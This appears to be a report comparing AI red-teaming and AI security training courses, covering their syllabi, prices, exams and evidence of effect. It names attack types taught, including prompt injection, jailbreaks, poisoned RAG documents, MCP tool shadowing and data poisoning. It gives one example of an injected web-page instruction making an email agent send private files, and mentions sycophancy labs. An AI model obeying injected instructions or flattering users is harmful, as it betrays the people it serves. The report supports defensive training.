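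AI-as-a-service platforms let customers train and run models on someone else's computers. Wiz, a cloud security company, tried an attack technique on several of them, including Hugging Face and Replicate, and reported that it worked. Thousands of customers keep private models and data on such services, so one weakness could affect many companies. A tester who knows only prompt injection would probably not look for this kind of weakness.

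Abraham Kang, Laurent Simon and Kunal Patel taught some of this material from the defender's side in "Theory and Practice: Machine Learning Security Threats and Vulnerabilities (Zero to Hero)", a four-day course in Las Vegas in 2025. The best-documented part is the supply-chain section, for which Simon published the exercises. Simon's *BlackHat USA 2025 Security Training* lists the skills required as "virtually none", because students run code that is already written. They first create and check provenance, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a piece of software. They then write rules about which software may run, and install Kyverno, a program that enforces such rules on a cluster of servers. The last of the five activities extends the method to training and running models.

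With these checks in place, an attacker can't simply swap an approved model for another. The checks don't help if the approved process trained the model on poisoned data, because the record of the model's origin will still be accurate. Provenance and the attacks in NVIDIA's course therefore involve different risks, and a company would need people who understand both.

Less is known about the rest of the Kang course. An earlier talk by Kang, outlined in Class Central's *Understanding Security Threats Against Machine - Deep Learning Applications*, began with neural networks and derivatives, then covered the fast gradient sign method and more elaborate ways of calculating an evasion. If the "theory" in the course title meant something similar, students would have learned why the worked example above succeeds before trying such attacks. Four days would be enough time for this, even for students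 who hadn't used calculus since school.

### Disasters and a mixed programme

Cignal, a company founded by former FBI staff, taught AI security through historic technological disasters, such as collapsing power grids and transport accidents caused by faulty software (Cignal, 2025). In two days of labs, students were to trace the root causes of such failures and to attack and defend AI systems, including classifiers, image-recognition models, generative models and agents. Eric Fiterman, Cignal's chief technology officer and a former FBI special agent, said the company had designed the course for people who would protect AI where failures have serious consequences. Cignal sells AI for airports and security checkpoints.

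The approach makes sense because one fault in a power grid can overload neighbouring lines and spread without any attacker. A group of connected AI agents might fail in a similar way if each relied on the previous one's mistake. A tester who looks only for intruders could miss this, as with the Responsible AI failures in Microsoft's course. But Cignal described the class in a press release a month beforehand, and didn't explain how a lab would get from a power cut to, say, data poisoning, which is the hard part of teaching this way.

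GTK Cyber's four-day AI Cyber Bootcamp covers the widest range of topics. Its first day in 2026 covered how LLMs work, how to prompt them for security tasks, and RAG, according to Givre, who promoted the course for the firm. The second day covered attacks, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned RAG documents and adversarial machine learning. The third covered system design and defensive uses of AI, and on the fourth students built agents to analyse logs, gather threat intelligence and do reconnaissance. They worked in Python and used Ollama, a program that runs language models on a local computer.

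Givre aims the bootcamp at security professionals and mentions no prerequisites. He claims that students in GTK Cyber's courses spend more than half of class time writing code, building models and running attacks. This is only a rough guide, because in the same post he says that the firm's two-day data science course is split evenly between teaching and labs, and that it lasts 32 hours, twice the figure Black Hat uses for two days.

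### How the courses divide their time

Only some of the trainers published enough detail to compare how they used their course time. The Kang course is probably similar to NVIDIA's in its use of mathematics, but this is a guess. RemoteThreat and Cignal published too little to include their courses in the comparison.

| Course | Model mathematics | Attacks on applications | Defence | Agents and MCP |
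|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2023–24 | Most modules | Part of the LLM module | Discussed, with no lab described | Neither listed |
| NotSoSecure, 2025 | Very little | Most modules and labs | Advice in several modules | Agents and plugins, no MCP |
| AppSecEngineer masterclass, 2026 | None | About a quarter | About half, including secure design | Both throughout |
| GTK Cyber bootcamp, 2026 | Parts of days 1 and 2 | Most of day 2 | Part of day 3 | Builds agents, no MCP listed |

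The shares are estimates from module lists, since none of the trainers published exact hours, but the difference between NVIDIA's course and AppSecEngineer's is large. Someone who completes NVIDIA's course should be able to explain why a classifier fails, but may never have restricted an agent's permissions. AppSecEngineer's graduates have done that, but may not know what a gradient is. AppSecEngineer's skills are probably more useful to a company that buys access to an LLM and connects it to its own data, while a company that trains its own fraud or malware detector needs the skills NVIDIA teaches.

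Agents entered the syllabi gradually. NVIDIA's module lists for 2023 and 2024 don't include them. Cignal covered them in the summer of 2025, and that December Bhargav's masterclass in London had them in its title. Anthropic released MCP only in November 2024, so the courses could hardly have added it much earlier than they did. By August 2026, both AppSecEngineer courses listed it as a topic.

The change is partly in terminology. NotSoSecure's module on insecure plugins already teaches students to exploit a tool that a developer has connected carelessly, which can happen with or without MCP. Shadowing is a newer problem because it requires an agent that loads tools from several sources at once, and MCP makes such agents much easier to build.

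## How the material spreads and what is known of its effect

Microsoft and NVIDIA have released parts of their courses for people who don't attend Black Hat. Much of the technical content is the same, but students working alone have no instructor to tell them why an attack failed or whether it really succeeded.

### Free and cheaper versions

Anyone can download Microsoft's twelve lab challenges, but running them requires a paid account for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Students working at home have no reviewers, so Microsoft leaves them to decide whether they have completed a challenge, and a beginner may count a vague answer as a success. The download also includes code for a contest platform, and an organiser can replace the challenges by editing a single file. A company with its own experienced tester could run something quite close to the original class.

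On 9 July 2025, Microsoft released *AI Red Teaming 101*, a free video series to go with the labs. It has ten episodes: two on the basics, four on attacks, one on defences and three on PyRIT. In the opening episode, Minnich and Lopez say they took the content from the introductory part of the training they gave at Black Hat, at the NDC conference, and to Microsoft staff and customers. They describe the Black Hat course as the full version.

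The videos are much shorter than the class. Tehsin, in *Hack Yourself with AI Red Teaming*, mentions "an hour of demonstrations", compared with just under 15 hours of teaching in a two-day course. Viewers also have no instructor to check their understanding. The defence episode covers Spotlighting, in which developers mark text from outside sources so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. They can put delimiters around the text, insert a special character throughout it, or encode it. Tehsin, for example, seems to have the encoding method backwards, describing the application as decoding the text before the model sees it, which would remove the marking.

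NVIDIA offers a self-paced course, "Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning", through its Deep Learning Institute. It will probably go out of date more slowly than Microsoft's labs, because gradients work the same way whatever model is current. But NVIDIA reported that students in its 2023 class asked many questions about how likely attacks were and what effect they would have. The answers depend on what the student's employer has built, so a notebook written in advance can't do much to answer them.

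Black Hat sells its own recorded course, led by Minnich and Lopez in partnership with Tinycode, for $799, a little over a quarter of what DEF CON charged for its two-day masterclass on agents. Black Hat's *On-Demand Training Courses* says students can ask the trainers questions and have six months to finish. It describes the recorded courses as preparation for the more technical live ones.

Informa Connect rates the $799 course as suitable for beginners, but students need intermediate Python. The course and the free videos both cover PyRIT and two multi-turn jailbreaks, Crescendo and Skeleton Key. The paid course adds an introduction to agents, exercises in writing attack scripts, and garak, an open-source program that tries a large collection of known attacks on a model. The free series is the better place to start for someone who mainly wants to learn about prompt injection.

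The sales page still describes Lopez as a member of Microsoft's AI Red Team, although he had moved to another Microsoft team before he recorded the free videos. The lessons may be newer than the page, but a buyer can't tell when the trainers recorded them.

### Repeat classes

Students at a live repeat of a course get most of what recordings leave out. For its masterclass, for example, DEF CON promised hints from the instructors so that every student would see at least one successful attack, and the labs stayed open in the evening for anyone who hadn't finished. Students still had to pay $3,000 and get to Las Vegas.

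Black Hat has also started taking AI courses to other cities. It scheduled a one-day introduction to attacking and defending AI systems for November 18, 2026 in Melbourne and November 23 in Sydney. In each city, a two-day course with the same title as the DEF CON masterclass followed within a few days. Students in Melbourne could take the two courses on consecutive days, and residents of either city did not have to fly to Las Vegas or Singapore. One day is enough for students to carry out a few attacks, but it leaves little time to repair a system and attack it again.

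### Courses that end in an exam

Several other companies taught the same skills in 2026, and some of them test their students. OffSec, which certifies penetration testers, released a self-paced course called *AI-300* on 31 March. Prices start at $1,749, and the course has 50 to 100 hours of material on attacking LLMs, RAG systems, groups of agents and the infrastructure they run on. OffSec expects students to have solid security skills already.

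The exam lasts 24 hours, under supervision, and candidates then have another 24 hours to submit a written report. They start from the public edge of a simulated company network and try to work their way in. OffSec awards points as follows:

- 15 for each machine with an AI weakness on the two main attack routes, and 10 for each with an ordinary weakness
- 15 for a separate machine with an AI weakness
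- 5 for the server that controls the network

The two routes have six machines in total and the maximum score is 100, so four of them must have AI weaknesses (4 × 15 + 2 × 10 + 15 + 5 = 100). The targets without AI weaknesses add up to only 25 points, so a conventional penetration tester who couldn't attack AI would fall far short of the 75 needed to pass.

Two more machines have no planted weakness and earn no points, so candidates may spend time on a target they can't break, as testers do in real work. Every Microsoft lab, by contrast, has a solution. OffSec also deducts points if a competent reader couldn't repeat the attack from the candidate's report. This seems a sensible requirement, because a red team has to explain its findings well enough for developers to fix them. OffSec doesn't mention any task in which candidates assess harmful content or bias, so the exam probably tests little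 of that part of the job.

The SANS Institute, a large security training company, offers *SEC536*, a course by Nethercott and Douglas. An early version archived in May 2026 lasted two days and had 10 labs. By November, the course had grown to three days and 15 labs, taken either live or as 18 hours of self-paced study. Students attack agents and MCP servers, and learn which control would have stopped each attack. Two labs cover the model's own behaviour, including one on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them. Students keep a copy of the exercises. GIAC, the certification body affiliated with SANS, will put a matching hands-on exam on general sale on 9 February 2027.

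SpecterOps, a security company best known for software that maps attack paths through corporate networks, released a shorter course with OpenAI in the autumn. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes eight hours of material, which students have 30 days to complete. About a third of the topics concern attacks on AI, and the rest cover building AI systems and using AI for security work. Students get OpenAI's latest models and its coding agent, Codex, so they at least practise on current technology.

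| Course | Length | Agents and MCP | What students receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Red Teaming 101 | 10 videos and 12 labs | No episode on either | No certificate mentioned |
| Black Hat on-demand | Self-paced, within 6 months | Introduction to agents | Badge for completing it |
| OffSec AI-300 | 50–100 hours | Groups of agents | Certification after a 24-hour exam |
| SANS SEC536 | 18 hours | Both | Preparation for a separate hands-on exam |
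| SpecterOps | 8 hours | Agents | No exam mentioned |

A Black Hat certificate is easy to mistake for proof of skill. Students earned the one for Microsoft's Singapore class by attending, but its credential page lists "AppSec" (application security) and "AI, ML, & Data Science" under skills and knowledge. The page also shows which job titles and employers are associated with the credential. An employer choosing between two otherwise similar candidates learns much more from a pass in OffSec's exam.

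Passing OffSec's exam doesn't show that the candidate could have done the work unaided, because the exam is open book and OffSec strongly encourages candidates to use AI at every stage. This is reasonable if testers also use AI at work, but it means the result reflects both the candidate and the AI they used, and a better model could make the same exam easier next year.

### Evidence of effect

There is very little evidence that Black Hat's AI courses change what students do at work. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Black Hat describe the courses but provide no enrolment figures, test scores or follow-up data on students. Even if Black Hat published its evaluation forms, they would mainly show whether students enjoyed the class.

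There is some indirect evidence of demand. Black Hat cancels classes that sell badly, so the repeated runs of Microsoft's course suggest that enough people paid for it. Informa Connect says in its biography of Abhay Bhargav that his training programmes have sold out, including at Black Hat USA. The biography is promotional and doesn't identify the programmes or give class sizes. Bhargav taught other security subjects before AI, so some of the sold-out classes may not have been about AI.

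NVIDIA thought most of its 2023 students were "just beginning their journey", which suggests that the course reached the right audience, since beginners have the most to learn from an introductory course. NVIDIA was pleased that they now had "a base camp from which to operate", which is a modest claim, but it didn't measure how much they had learned.

It is just as hard to judge how widely Microsoft's published labs are used. Microsoft's page for them lists six contributors and 13 sets of changes, so few people have helped develop them, but many more could have downloaded and used them without contributing.

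Tehsin's post is a rare account from a student, though it covers the videos, not the class. Tehsin advises companies to copy one of their chatbots, attack the copy with PyRIT for half an hour, fix what they find and run the same attack again. The videos clearly gave Tehsin a practical plan, but Tehsin reports no results from trying it.

The evidence that employers want these skills is more opinion than data. At Black Hat in August 2026, Jon Oltsik, an analyst at theCUBE Research, said that organisations would need AI penetration testers to examine their agents, as well as specialists in AI rules and regulation. *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA* (Knight, 2026) supports the claim of a skills gap with a finding from the security firm Mandiant that the median time between an attacker's first access and full compromise had fallen to 22 seconds, from more than eight hours in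 2022. The finding is a good argument for faster, more automated defence, but it doesn't show how many companies want to hire someone who can attack an AI system, or whether a two-day course would make a candidate more attractive to them.

### The complaint about history

On 6 August 2024, the last day of Microsoft's first Black Hat class, Sven Cattell gave a keynote called *"Secure AI" is 20 years old* at BSides Las Vegas, another security conference. He dated the first documented vulnerability in a machine learning model to 2004 and said that some teams had managed AI risk for over a decade. He complained that a new wave of "AI red teamers" didn't know this history. He said some were protecting brands by making it harder for LLMs to say bad things, while others were testing for bias. He argued that neither was really red teaming, because there was no adversary. He included himself in the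 criticism because he had organised what he called the "misnamed" Generative Red Team event at DEF CON the year before.

The complaint about the name is partly right. Minnich and Lopez acknowledge that AI red teaming differs from the traditional kind, because the product's developers know about the test and the testers imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. Minnich and Lopez weren't replying to Cattell, but their description suggests the best reply. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a distressed user has failed even if no adversary was involved, and someone has to look for such failures before release.

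The name still matters because a company that pays for an "AI red team" and receives a bias assessment may wrongly believe that someone has tested its product against attackers. The confusion is older than Microsoft's course. A talk on Microsoft's perspective, listed in AI Village's *DEFCON 30 Saturday Schedule*, drew on conversations with more than 15 AI red teams and reported little agreement about what the term meant.

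NVIDIA built most of its course from the older research and told students that the field had an established academic history, so the charge of ignoring history doesn't fit it. The charge fits Microsoft's free series better, because none of the ten episodes is about evading a classifier, poisoning training data or copying a model.

A tester can find plenty of failures in chatbots without knowing this history, which is more useful for judging defences. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a published defence for image classifiers. Its developers had an explanation for why following the gradient in the direction that should have increased the model's errors made it more accurate. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and the model's accuracy under attack fell to 5%, compared with 92% on unaltered images.

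The original test had failed to break the defence because it was a bad test. Someone who knows cases like this will be slower to trust a guardrail just because PyRIT couldn't get past it. Cattell is therefore right that new testers should learn the history, but they can do useful work before then.

### Labs from 2024 and models from 2026

Microsoft's labs still teach the basic weakness behind prompt injection, but their difficulty ratings may no longer be reliable. Microsoft wrote the challenges in 2024, and its setup instructions suggest GPT-4o, which came out that May. Students can choose another model, but with an old one they may succeed easily and overestimate how vulnerable current products are. With a new one, they may fail an "easy" lab and not know whether they made a mistake or the model has improved. An instructor could test the labs on a new model before class and adjust them,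 but someone working alone can't easily do this.

The labs are also all built around chat. When a student plants an instruction in a web page, the worst result is a misleading answer. The same instruction could make an agent with access to email send private files to a stranger. To test the agent properly, the student would also need to find out which tools it has, whose permissions it uses and which actions need human approval. AppSecEngineer's masterclass and SEC536 both include exercises on agents and MCP. Someone who has completed the Microsoft labs would benefit from taking one of these next, especially if their employer already uses agents.

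Testers' work has also changed. In Microsoft's labs, students type every message themselves unless they set up PyRIT. OffSec warns candidates that they will probably find its exam "extremely challenging" without AI.
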